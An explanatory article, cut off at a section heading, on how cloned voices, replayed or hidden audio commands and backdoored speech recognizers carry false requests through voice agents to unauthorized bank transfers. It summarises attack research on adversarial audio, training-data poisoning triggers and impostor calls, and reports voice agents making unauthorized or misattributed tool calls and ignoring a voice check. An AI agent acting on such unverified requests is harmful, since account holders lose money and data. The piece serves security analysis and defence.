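# How one falsified speech input can pass through a voice agent and end in an unauthorized action

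## How does a voice agent turn speech into an action, and what can be false about the speech?

A voice agent is a system that carries out spoken requests by calling software functions. Examples include a smart speaker that turns off a lamp and a bank's phone system that moves money between accounts. Bispham (2020), in *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, dates the first commercial assistant to 2011, when Apple released Siri. Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014, Microsoft's Cortana in 2015 and Google Assistant in 2016, and people used them for tasks such as web searches, diary entries and emails. Agents now also move money, refill prescriptions and close accounts on live phone lines, as Mangla reports in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026).

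Suppose a thief phones a bank using a clone of an account holder's voice, which is synthetic speech that sounds like that person. A voice agent answers, and the cloned voice says, "Send 4,000 dollars to my new landlord." Customers make requests like this every day, so nothing in the wording is suspicious, and only the speaker's identity is false.

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes that the caller is who they claim to be, from authorization, which decides whether that person may have this action carried out now. Authorization depends on authentication. If a bank mistakes a thief for the customer, it can check the balance, the daily limit and the account's permissions correctly and still pay the thief. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built a mock bank call center for security tests. It follows the usual order, first authenticating the caller with a PIN, security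 questions or a prompt for several proofs at once, then letting the caller check balances or transfer funds.

### From a sound wave to a bank transfer

The classic design has a handful of stages, which Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, in *Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface*, set out in 2019. A microphone captures the sound. Speech recognition turns the audio into text. Intent classification maps the sentence to one of the requests the system can serve, together with its details (the "slots"), such as payee and amount. A dialogue manager keeps track of the conversation and picks the next step, and action dispatch calls the function that changes something in the world. With the thief's sentence as input, the data look roughly like this:

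| Stage | Receives | Outputs | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio capture | Sound in a room or on a phone line | A waveform: about 72,000 numbers for three seconds at 24,000 samples per second | Most of the evidence of where the sound came from |
| Speech recognition | The waveform | "send 4,000 dollars to my new landlord" | The voice, the tone, background sounds |
| Intent classification | The text string | TransferMoney; amount = 4000 USD; payee = "my new landlord" | Any wording that fits no slot |
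| Dialogue state | The intent, its slots and the earlier turns | The same request, now with the landlord's name and account number | Usually, any difference between one speaker and another |
| Action dispatch | The completed request | transfer(payee, 4000, "USD", session token) | The conversation |

Most of the loss happens in speech recognition. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes four steps in a typical recognizer. First, a filter removes frequencies beyond the range of a human voice and stretches too quiet to be speech. Other sounds still get through if they are loud enough and within that range. Second, the software cuts the signal into frames of about 20 milliseconds and extracts a few acoustic features from each, roughly the dominant frequencies. Third, a trained model matches those features to text. Finally, the software ranks the candidate texts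 using grammar and context.

None of these steps identifies the speaker, and developers want it that way. They train recognizers on recordings of many people so that the same words produce the same text whoever says them, as Krčo, Dodd and colleagues explain in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Bispham traces this decades-old aim to AT&T Bell Laboratories, where engineers wanted automated call centers that could handle large numbers of callers who pronounced the same words differently. The same design helps a bank serve all its customers, whatever their voices sound like.

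Mangla tested what else transcripts leave out by running calls, mostly synthetic, through a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The calls contained cues that a good human operator would act on. The transcripts dropped 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events, such as a medical monitor beeping. Losing a second voice can matter a good deal on a call to a bank, because American guidance on elder fraud treats a voice coaching the caller as a red flag.

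Once the sentence is text, the bank's software must work out what the caller wants. A language model now often does intent classification and slot filling in one step, though dedicated services still exist, and their data formats are public. In Lex, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for building voice and text bots, each slot holds the words the customer used, the system's interpretation of them and a list of possible resolved values. "4,000 dollars" gives an amount, but "my new landlord" does not give a payee, because the account has no landlord on file. The payee is therefore missing from the dialogue state, so the agent asks for a name and an account number, and the thief supplies both. Lex can also have the agent read the details back and ask whether they are right. This helps catch a misheard amount, but it doesn't stop the thief, who will confirm the details.

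When the required slots are full, Lex passes a structured message to the developer's own code, which performs the action. According to AWS's documentation, the message records whether the customer spoke, typed or pressed keys. It also includes a session identifier, the transcript, alternative transcriptions, the candidate intents with confidence scores, and an estimate of the customer's sentiment. It has no dedicated field for who spoke, so a developer who wants that information has to add it through a free-form set of attributes that the calling application fills in.

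The last line of the table contains a session token, a string that ties each function call to the account the system opened the session for. In the running example, the bank's system opened the session by looking up the phone number displayed on the call. This lookup identifies an account but does not verify who is talking. From then on, every request carries the token and is treated as though the account holder had made it.

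A mistake becomes serious at what *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment boundary, the point at which an interpretation that the system could still revise turns into stored state, a plan or an executable request. If a mistake about the landlord is caught before this boundary, the bank only has to repeat a question, but a mistake that gets past it costs somebody 4,000 dollars.

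### Cascaded systems and audio-native models

A cascaded system is a voice agent with separate components for speech recognition, language and speech synthesis. An audio-native model is a language model that receives audio directly instead of a transcript. Developers can buy either. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide describes three arrangements. In a chained pipeline, the application manages each stage and can inspect the text passed between stages. In the second arrangement, a single model interprets the audio, selects an action and speaks the reply. In a mixed arrangement, one model receives and produces speech at the same time, while a separate backend does the reasoning and calls the tools.

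Product names don't reliably show whether a system is audio-native or a cascade. Mangla calls a system audio-native if the audio reaches the model that chooses the tool. If a text model chooses the tool from a transcript, the system is a cascade, even when the vendor sells it as a speech model. By that rule, the mixed arrangement could also be a cascade if only text reaches the backend.

A language model can also take in speech without a transcript. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of system that do this. One kind feeds the model continuous numerical representations of the audio through a learned adaptor, and the other splits the audio into discrete tokens and treats them much like pieces of words. In both, information about the voice can still be present when the model selects a function. The resulting function call looks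 the same as in a cascade, with a payee, an amount and a session token.

Xu and colleagues note that a cascade's intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate, but that a cascade also adds delay, lets errors build up from stage to stage, and loses intonation and overlapping speech. Audio-native models can keep those cues, but their internal decisions are harder to see. If the bank's agent were audio-native, an auditor might have no text to read unless the bank produced it separately.

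### The check on the speaker is a side branch

Speaker verification compares a voice with an enrolled sample to test a claimed identity. In practice, it more often runs in parallel with the main pipeline than as a gate at the front. The same audio goes to the recognizer and, if the operator has installed one, to the verifier, but the pipeline can carry a request through to an action with or without a verifier.

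In *Homebot* (2026), developers describe a home assistant they built with this layout. The final transcript becomes an ordinary inbound message, so spoken requests use the same tools and skills as typed ones. When optional speaker verification is on, the software compares a numerical summary of the user's speech with the enrolled samples and adds a family member's identifier to the data accompanying the request. This is mostly for personalization, which requires telling household members apart, a much easier task than stopping a thief.

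Two large cloud providers have recently dropped voice-based identity checks while keeping speech recognition. Microsoft set 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for speaker recognition in its Azure speech service, with no change to speech-to-text, according to its *What is speaker recognition?* page. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, which authenticated callers by voice in Amazon's contact-center product. Amazon launched Voice ID in 2021 and closed it to new customers in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. As that headline suggests, other vendors still sell such checks, but a bank has to obtain one separately, whereas speech recognition comes with the platform.

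If the bank does run a check, it needs a place to record the result. Provenance is a record of where an input came from and how its source was checked. *OneVoice* (2026) proposes a common record format for speech pipelines that keeps provenance alongside the transcript and its timing. The proposal suggests that ordinary pipelines still lack an agreed place to store provenance.

### Four things that can be false

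Falsified speech is audio whose speaker, source or apparent words are not what the system takes them to be. Wang and colleagues put part of this into symbols. Let *x* be the audio and *c* the context of the interaction. The system makes an estimate *G* of who produced the speech, ŝ, and whom they were addressing, d̂. An authorization policy *P* then returns 1 (permit) or 0 (refuse) for the requested operation *u*:

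$$(\hat{s}, \hat{d}) = G(x, c), \qquad \hat{a} = P(\hat{s}, \hat{d}, u, c), \qquad a^* = P(s^*, d^*, u, c)$$

The starred letters stand for the true speaker and addressee, and *a*\* is the decision the policy would give for them. A security failure occurs when â = 1 but *a*\* = 0. A caller who uses a cloned voice to ask for the branch's opening hours causes no failure, because the bank would tell anyone. If the caller asks for 4,000 dollars and the agent approves the request, that is a security failure, though the policy can still be flawless.

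The equations take the operation *u* as given. That leaves out cases where the request itself is wrong, because the audio misled the recognizer or because someone tampered with the recognizer beforehand. With those included there are four falsehoods, and they look surprisingly alike by the time they are text:

| What is false | What happens on the call | Transcript | What a person replaying the recording would notice |
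|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | A cloned voice asks for the transfer | "send 4,000 dollars to my new landlord" | Perhaps nothing |
| The source or addressee | The account holder is on the line, and a television or another person in the room says the sentence | "send 4,000 dollars to my new landlord" | A different voice, if the command is audible at all |
| The words | Altered audio sounds like a question about opening hours | "send 4,000 dollars to my new landlord" | The recording and the transcript disagree |
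| The recognizer | The account holder asks for the balance | "what is my balance send 4,000 dollars to my new landlord" | The transcript contains a sentence nobody said |

A false speaker can be a voice clone, a replayed recording of the real person or a human mimic. Replay requires a recording that contains suitable words, so it is hard to use when the agent asks for something like an account number, whereas a clone can say anything. In all three cases the transcript is accurate, and an auditor who compared it with a recording of the conversation would find no errors.

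Speech has a false source when it comes from somewhere the system did not expect, and a false addressee when the speaker was talking to somebody else. Neither requires imitating anyone. Bispham mentions a house door that a person outside could open by shouting a command to Siri. Bispham and colleagues also retell an episode with no attacker or human speaker in the room. A Google Home speaker read out an answer, a nearby Amazon Echo treated it as a command, and the Echo's reply triggered the Google Home in turn, starting a loop that could have gone on indefinitely.

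Falsified speech also includes speech hidden inside other audio, provided that the attacker started from a spoken command and disguised it. Attackers can shift a command to frequencies above human hearing or distort it until people take it for noise. The transcript still contains the command in plain words, even though a victim standing next to the device may have noticed nothing unusual.

A transcript can contain words that a human listener would not hear in the audio. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings of an ordinary sentence and a clip of Verdi's *Requiem* too slightly for a listener to notice. Mozilla's DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recognition program, transcribed both as an instruction to open a malicious website, as The Next Web (2018) reported. Bispham used strings of nonsense words that Google Assistant took for commands. Bispham also tried apparently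 unrelated sentences on Alexa. That experiment is hard to classify because it targeted language understanding, so the transcript can be accurate and the falsehood appears only when the software assigns an intent.

A compromised recognizer transcribes words that nobody said. The attacker needs access to the model before the bank installs it, through a tampered training set or a dishonest supplier, but may not need access to the phone call. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used everyday sounds as triggers. Tampering with 5 percent of the training samples gave an attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that reach their goal) near 100 percent. Krčo and colleagues trained recognizers to append an instruction for a 5,000-dollar transfer whenever one chosen person spoke. This is the only case where authenticating the caller cannot help,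 because the caller really is the account holder.

### From switched-on consoles to moved money

The earliest incidents were accidents caused by broadcasts. In June 2014, the actor Aaron Paul said "Xbox on" in a television advert for Microsoft's Xbox One, and some viewers' consoles carried out the command, according to Engadget's *Aaron Paul is messing with people's Xbox Ones* (2014). In January 2017, a news anchor reported that a six-year-old had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through Alexa, and several viewers' Echo devices began placing the same order, according to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list...*.

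Three months later, Burger King did it on purpose. Its advert of 12 April 2017 ended with an actor leaning into the camera and asking Google what a Whopper is (Kell, 2017, *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*). Google's devices soon stopped responding to the advert but still answered a live person who asked the same question. Google had apparently registered the sound clip and blocked it, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017).

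Researchers had meanwhile been asking whether an attacker could do this without the owner noticing. Carlini and colleagues called voice "a broadcast channel open to any attacker" who can make a sound near the device. In 2016 they played mangled commands to two phones in a conference room, from about three meters away, and paid people online to transcribe the same audio. The phones recognized the mangled "OK Google" in 95 percent of trials, while people understood it in 22 percent. "Call 911" was barely disguised, since people understood it in 94 percent of trials and the phones recognized it in 40 percent. The phones did not pick up the speech beyond 3.5 meters.

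Even so, the techniques spread quickly. Bispham and colleagues date inaudible commands to 2017. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) then reported unintelligible audio that worked on all 12 models tested, seven of them commercial. One of the seven was Microsoft's speaker recognition service, so the weakness extended beyond transcription to software that identifies speakers.

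All this was fairly harmless because assistants could do only a few things. The harms Carlini and colleagues considered in 2016 were posting the owner's location on Twitter, switching on airplane mode or opening a web page that carried malware. The slides for their talk listed a text to a premium-rate number as a current danger and "Okay google, pay John $100" as a possible future one. Spoken payments were already possible by January 2017, when Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) pointed out that an iPhone would send money on a spoken instruction if its owner had linked Siri to the payment app Venmo.

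A hidden command had to reach a particular device, usually from within a few meters, and its owner might be standing beside it. A thief with a cloned voice can phone a bank from anywhere, and the account holder need not be there to hear anything odd. The range of available actions has also grown. Besides a bank, Li and colleagues simulate an IT help desk that resets passwords, recovers accounts and grants access rights. A fraudulent transfer takes one sum, but a fraudulent password reset lets the caller log in later as the employee without any voice check.

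Google could block the one recording Burger King used. The bank has no such recording to block, and it cannot block the sentence itself because the account holder may call next month and say the same thing.

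## Why can't the later stages tell that the speaker was never authenticated?

If the thief asks for a transfer in the same words the account holder would use, the thief's call differs from the account holder's only in the voice. The later stages of a cascade never receive the voice. They work from the transcript and whatever information the bank already has about the call, such as the number it came from.

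### How much a transcript can reveal about the speaker

Let *S* be the speaker, *Y* the speaker's audio and *T* the transcript. For simplicity, assume *S* is either the account holder or a thief. The mutual information *I*(*S*;*Y*) measures, in bits, how much the audio reduces uncertainty about who is speaking. It is zero if the audio reveals nothing about that.

In a cascade, the recognizer has only the audio to work from, so *T* depends on *S* only through *Y*. Under that condition a standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, guarantees that

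$$I(S;T) \le I(S;Y)$$

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that the audio and the transcript jointly carry about the speaker:

$$I(S;Y,T) = I(S;Y) + I(S;T\mid Y) = I(S;T) + I(S;Y\mid T)$$

Anyone who already has the audio learns nothing about *S* from the transcript, so *I*(*S*;*T*|*Y*) is zero. This leaves *I*(*S*;*Y*) = *I*(*S*;*T*) + *I*(*S*;*Y*|*T*), and the inequality follows because mutual information is never negative. The last term is the loss, which is what someone who had read the transcript could still learn about *S* from the audio.

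*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines "acoustic surplus" as the information that audio carries about a label minus the information that the transcript carries about it. The surplus is close to zero for the topic of a news story, because the words are enough to identify it, but it can be large for sarcasm. Billa did not study speaker identity, but the definition works for any label, and the transcript of a seven-word transfer request reveals very little about who made it.

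The theorem applies again at each later stage. If software computes an intent, a dialogue state or a risk score from *T* alone, the result can't carry more information about *S* than *T* does, even with a better language model.

An upper limit doesn't establish how much the bank actually loses, though. For that, Bayes' rule is more useful:

$$\frac{P(\text{thief}\mid T)}{P(\text{owner}\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid \text{thief})}{P(T\mid \text{owner})}\times\frac{P(\text{thief})}{P(\text{owner})}$$

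The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this transcript is from each speaker. Suppose both say the same sentence and the recognizer transcribes it correctly both times. The transcripts are identical, so the ratio is 1 and reading the text doesn't change the odds. If one call in 10,000 comes from a thief, the best guess from the text is that every caller is genuine, which is right 9,999 times in 10,000 but stops no thieves. Any rule that flags a tenth of the thieves from the text will also flag a tenth of the customers who said the same thing.

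Transcription can remove all the information the audio carries about *S*. In a test with equal numbers of real and cloned callers, whom a perfect listener could always tell apart by ear, the audio carries one bit about *S*. If every caller reads the same script and the recognizer makes no mistakes, the transcripts are identical and carry zero bits about *S*.

All this assumes that recognizers transcribe a clone as well as they transcribe a person. If they made more mistakes on synthetic speech, those mistakes would be a clue, but there is little sign that they do. Billa fed synthetic voices to a cascade, which classified news topics with 85.0 percent accuracy and sentiment with 88.5 percent. The test had no human readings of the same texts for comparison, but such scores would be very unlikely with garbled transcripts. Researchers also build test suites out of synthetic callers, which would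 be pointless if recognizers could not transcribe them. Mangla admitted a clip to the benchmark only if an independent recognizer recovered its words.

### Confidence scores measure something else

Recognizers and intent classifiers often attach a confidence score to their output. Recognition confidence estimates how likely the words are to be right given the audio, and intent confidence estimates how likely the meaning is to be right given the words. Neither score takes the speaker's identity into account, so a high score doesn't show that a request is safe. A clear voice clone making a common customer request will score high on both.

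A genuine customer may well get a lower confidence score than a thief using a cloned voice. In *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services*, Dhagat, Dabhi and colleagues (2026) built a bank's phone agent and found that moderate office noise reduced its recognition accuracy by 5 percent. A thief who plays a cloned voice straight into the phone line avoids that noise. If the bank raised its confidence threshold for large transfers, it would turn away some customers calling from noisy places and still send the thief the money.

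Passing along more of the uncertainty about what the caller said doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues describe older dialogue systems that kept several competing transcriptions and used them all to estimate what the user wanted. This is a good way to avoid sending 14,000 dollars when the caller said 4,000, but the system would still treat every transcription as a request from the same presumed customer.

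People can hear distress or hesitation in a voice, but according to Mangla, the speech-recognition vendors that report callers' sentiment say in their documentation that they compute it from the transcript. A sentiment score therefore has the same limit as everything else derived from *T*.

### The policy works from an estimate of the speaker

In the authorization formula from Wang and colleagues, the bank's policy *P* only ever receives ŝ, the estimate of the speaker. For the thief's call, the system's decision and the correct one are

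$$\hat{a} = P(\text{account holder},\ \text{agent},\ \text{transfer},\ c) = 1$$

$$a^* = P(\text{thief},\ \text{agent},\ \text{transfer},\ c) = 0$$

The policy gives the right answer for the input in each line. The error lies in the name that other software passes to it.

The general formula allows the system to use the audio *x* for this estimate, but the bank in the running example relies on its phone-number lookup alone:

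$$\hat{s} = G(x, c) = \text{owner}(\text{displayed number})$$

Since *x* does not appear on the right-hand side, any voice on that line yields the same ŝ. The cloned voice does, and the customer's teenage son or a television in the kitchen would too. Speech from the television would also not be addressed to the agent.

A bank can improve the estimate by adding speaker verification, which makes ŝ as reliable as that check. Even with a perfect estimate, the bank would only have authenticated the speaker. It could, for example, correctly recognize a relative whom the customer allows to see the balance but not to move money. Wang and colleagues found few studies that connect the speaker's identity, the authority behind an instruction and permission for the particular action.

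### How each component relies on another one's check

A bank's voice agent can end up paying a stranger because the developers of each component have some reason to think that another component has checked the speaker's identity.

Later stages often can't tell because the software sets a session variable such as "authenticated = true" once a caller passes a check, and later code reads that variable instead of checking again. Dhagat and colleagues' agent first looks for the caller's number in the bank's database. For critical tasks, such as blocking a card, it also asks for a PIN, which the caller can speak or key in. These checks establish only that someone on a line showing a registered number had the PIN, though Dhagat and colleagues conclude that they ensure the account's authorized owner is performing all the transactions. Their security test consisted of entering wrong PINs, which the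 agent refused, so it didn't cover a stranger with the right PIN, who would have passed.

Their agent runs on Google's Dialogflow CX, where top-level routines can write session parameters that the whole agent can read. An "authenticated" flag could be stored there, and any later step could rely on it. But such a flag is a single bit, so it can't record how the bank checked the caller, how long ago, or whether the same person is still talking. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, instead define the set of authenticated sources separately for each time step, so that a user who logs out is removed from the set. They argue that a system must keep verifying, because a violation at one step corrupts the context for every step after it. If the software sets a flag in the first minute and never updates it, the set stays fixed, and the flag remains true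 even if the customer hands the phone to somebody else after entering the PIN.

The transcript also gains authority from its place in the model's input. Chat models take a conversation as a list of messages with roles such as system, user and tool, and a voice agent usually passes the transcript to the model as a user message. That label presents an unauthenticated speaker's words as the user's request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question the user's authority when an instruction arrives. Such training would not help much if the model had only the text.

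This is also why defenses against prompt injection miss the thief. Prompt injection usually means planting instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page, and defenses look for instructions that turn up where only data should be. The thief's instruction turns up exactly where instructions belong. Siu and colleagues list four properties that a secure action must have, and the transfer appears to have all of them:

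- The agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorized, since the "user" asked for a transfer.
- The function call serves that objective.
- The account holder has permission to use the account, so no information crosses a boundary.
- The instruction comes from an authenticated source, according to the session.

Only the last is false, and the system would test it by consulting the record that is wrong.

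Tools are the last place where the speaker's identity could be checked, but their developers tend to rely on the agent for this. In *μ-Bench*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) put voice agents in simulated conversations with several people who had different permissions. Each tool call named the person asking, and the software checked that person's permissions, but nothing checked the name against the voice. Lin and colleagues say tool frameworks work this way. In one session about a restaurant booking, a participant called Cameron, who had no permission to use any tool, asked for the size of the party. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live mistook Cameron for Avery, who could read the booking, looked it up twice in Avery's name, and gave Cameron the answer. Although nobody was impersonating anyone, between 22 and 72 percent of the sessions with tools contained at least one unauthorized or misattributed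 call across four voice agents.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are frameworks for connecting language models to tools. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its particular values, should be permitted. They leave that check to the application's developer, which is defensible as long as the developer realizes it. LangChain, for instance, looks up the requested tool by name, typically validates the form of the arguments and runs the tool. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

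Put together, the thief's call passes every check on its way through the bank:

| Component | What it checks | Result | What its developers leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-number lookup | Does the displayed number belong to an account? | Yes | Whether the account holder is speaking |
| Speech recognition | Which words fit the audio best? | A clear match | Who said them |
| Language model | What does the user want, and are the details complete? | A transfer, complete | Whether the user is the customer |
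| Agent framework | Does the tool exist, and do the arguments have the right form? | Yes | Whether to permit this call |
| Authorization policy | May the account holder send 4,000 dollars? | Yes | Whether the account holder asked |
| Payment service | Is the agent's credential valid? | Yes | Why the agent sent the request |

Adding a voice check to the first row would not be enough if the language model could ignore it. In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) gave a billing-support agent a tool that compared the caller's first utterance with the account holder's enrolled voice. They set its threshold so that it accepted the account holder and rejected every impostor in the test. Any failure therefore came from how the agent used the tool. In 117 impostor calls to 13 versions of the agent, mostly with different language models, impostors still obtained account details or a change to the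 account 40 times. The rate may not carry over to a real bank, because all the callers had synthetic voices and the test covered one kind of business.

### Is the voice agent a confused deputy?

Security researchers often call a program that fails this way a "confused deputy", because someone else gets it to misuse its authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Norm Hardy told a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler at Tymshare kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

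Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and could not indicate which it was using for each file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two. The compiler could then try to open the debugging file with only the user's authority, and the operating system would refuse. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no token for it to give the compiler.

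Whether the bank's agent is a confused deputy depends on the definition. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions: the requester lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the requester sends a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The thief's call meets all four. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses a narrower description, closer to Hardy's, in which the program cannot tell which of its several authorities applies. The thief's call doesn't fit this description well, because the agent has not mixed up two authorities. It uses the account holder's authority for a request that its records attribute to the account holder.

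Hardy's remedies would not stop the transfer, because they all apply after authentication has succeeded, and a cloned voice defeats authentication. If the bank's agent could submit the transfer on the caller's authority alone, the transfer would still go through, because the bank has the caller on record as the account holder. This approach worked at Tymshare because the operating system had the right user on record. Capabilities would not help either, since the bank would give the account's token to whoever passed its identity check, much as it already does with the session token.

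Hardy's account fits much better when the real customer is on the line and a television or a visitor speaks the command. The agent then carries out someone else's command with the customer's authority, because it can't tell the two sources apart. Cameron's borrowed look at the restaurant booking is similar.

*Authorization Architectures* also describes a text-based case. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages asks for a payment. The agent forwards that request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the agent that called it, but it can't detect that the request came from an email. A full record of where each instruction came from would reveal the email. On the thief's call, the same kind of record would identify "the customer" as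 the source, unless it also showed how the bank had verified the caller's identity.

### Wording and context still carry some evidence

A good objection to the argument from information loss is that thieves and customers aren't equally likely to say the words in question, so the likelihood ratio isn't exactly 1. People have habits of phrasing, and a thief has more reason than most customers to ask for a new payee. A bank also has evidence that doesn't come from the audio, such as the device, the time of day and the payment history. The data processing inequality limits only what software can derive from the audio, so it doesn't apply to that evidence.

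A speaker's wording gives some evidence of who is speaking, but it is weak. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on pairs of podcast transcripts, asking how likely it was that the same person had spoken in both. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Guessing gives 50 percent. With samples of about 200 words from different episodes, the two best models scored between 25 and 29 percent. When both samples came from the same episode, so that subject matter was less of a clue, they scored 32 to 35 percent. With samples of 50 words from different episodes, still seven times the length of the thief's sentence, they scored 33 to 35 percent. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (Aggazzotti and Smith, 2025) reports that systems that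 analyze the voice itself can reach about 1 percent in good conditions, though that figure applies only when the voice is genuine.

A bank would want to let very few strangers through. At a threshold where 1 percent of different-speaker pairs passed as the same person, the best model in Tsaprazlis and colleagues' test recognized 27.7 percent of the true matches. A bank with those results would have to challenge about 72 percent of its real customers. The podcast speakers in the test also weren't trying to sound like each other, whereas a thief who has read a customer's messages could copy their phrasing.

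Phone banking is probably a harder setting as well. Callers who want to send money all talk about the same thing, so the topic doesn't help tell them apart. Aggazzotti and Smith cite an earlier benchmark in which every model fell almost to chance when the researchers strictly controlled the topic. Their own method, which counts features of style such as common words and characters, did best under the strictest control, so topic may matter less than that benchmark suggested. But they used transcripts typed by people, which preserve the false starts and "umms" that help set speakers apart. In Mangla's test of 150 calls, Whisper's transcripts kept none of the added fillers or repetitions. Aggazzotti, Wiesner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* that models trained on clean transcripts do not work well on automatic ones.

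Context can provide stronger evidence. Banks use fraud analytics, software that compares a transaction with the account's history and with known patterns of fraud. Suppose again that one call in 10,000 comes from a thief. Suppose also, using ratios invented for illustration, that thieves are 20 times as likely as customers to ask to pay a new payee and 50 times as likely to call from an unfamiliar device. A request for a new payee then raises the chance that the caller is a thief to about 1 in 500. If the call also comes from an unfamiliar device, the chance rises to about 1 in 11. That is reason enough to hold the payment or ask for another proof of identity, though ten of every eleven such callers would still be genuine.

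The second step treats the two signals as independent, but they often aren't. A customer who has just moved has a new landlord and may well have a new phone too. The analytics detect requests that differ from the account's history, and changes in a genuine customer's life can produce the same differences as fraud.

They also miss a thief whose request looks ordinary. Asking for a balance or a recent transaction is routine, and the answer may help the thief on the next call. If the false input comes from a voice in the room or a tampered recognizer, the call is still made from the customer's own phone, so the number and device are right and the hour is probably normal. Only the payee would stand out, unless someone had added it on an earlier call.

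## Do models that hear the audio directly solve the problem?

An audio-native model receives the caller's voice, which transcription discards, along with the words. In principle, it could detect that the person asking for 4,000 dollars doesn't sound like the account holder, and refuse. To do this, it would need a reference for the account holder's voice, such as an enrolled recording in its input. Without one, it could at most detect that the voice changed partway through the call.

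### Can the models tell two voices apart?

In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models that had not been trained to compare speakers. They put two recordings in each prompt and asked the model to describe both speakers' gender, accent, tone, prosody and speech rate. The model then had to answer whether the speakers were the same person and give a confidence score from 0 (certainly different) to 100 (certainly the same). The researchers needed the score because they couldn't calculate an equal error rate from yes-or-no answers alone. Having the models write the score as text also let the researchers test commercial models that return only text.

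The recordings came from VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 clips of 1,251 celebrities, cut from YouTube interviews. Researchers use three standard lists of clip pairs from the collection, called original, extended and hard. The hard list never pairs a man with a woman. The last row of the table shows a dedicated speaker verifier's results on the same lists.

| Model | Original | Extended | Hard (same gender only) | Trials without a usable score |
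|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 22.62% | 21.88% | 38.91% | 0.05% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 32.90% | 31.00% | 31.51% | 76.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.15% | 37.09% | 47.55% | 16.56% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 37.01% | 34.83% | 45.43% | 0.68% |
| Kimi-Audio (7B) | 43.58% | 43.02% | 43.93% | 16.12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.13% | 45.64% | 44.26% | 0.38% |
| ECAPA-TDNN (dedicated verifier) | 0.89% | 0.45% | 0.96% | – |

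Random guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent. A bank that relied on the best of the six models would accept more than a fifth of strangers and turn away the same share of its customers. With the dedicated verifier, both error rates would be below 1 percent.

The models' limited success probably came partly from telling men from women. When GPT-4o-audio, Qwen and the two Gemini models named a speaker's gender, they were right more than 91 percent of the time. On the hard list, where gender doesn't help, GPT-4o-audio's error rate rose from 22.62 to 38.91 percent, and Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also got clearly worse. The other three models hardly changed, but two of them were already close to guessing.

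The protocol may understate what the models can do. No model used more than 16 different confidence values, so the scale was crude. Thebaud and colleagues also left out trials without a usable score, so the figure for Audio Flamingo 3 rests on about a quarter of its trials. *TS-SP* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a finer measure, the difference between the log-probabilities that a model assigns to "Yes" and "No". This helped only a little, with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reaching 32.03 percent on the original list.

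An older model, Qwen2-Audio, answered "Yes, the same speaker" to essentially every pair on all three lists. The finer measure, based on the model's underlying probabilities, still gave an equal error rate of 33.39 percent on the original list, which is much too high to be useful but better than guessing. The model had some information about who was speaking, but its answers did not reflect it.

These models are no longer the newest. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues tested four voice agents with tools, including GPT-Realtime-2. The agents scored between 76 and 85 percent on attribution, which measures whether an agent's replies reflect who asked for what and who was speaking to whom. The scores suggest that newer agents still lose track of speakers fairly often, but they can't be compared with equal error rates because attribution depends on both recognizing voices and following a conversation.

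### Adding a sense of identity

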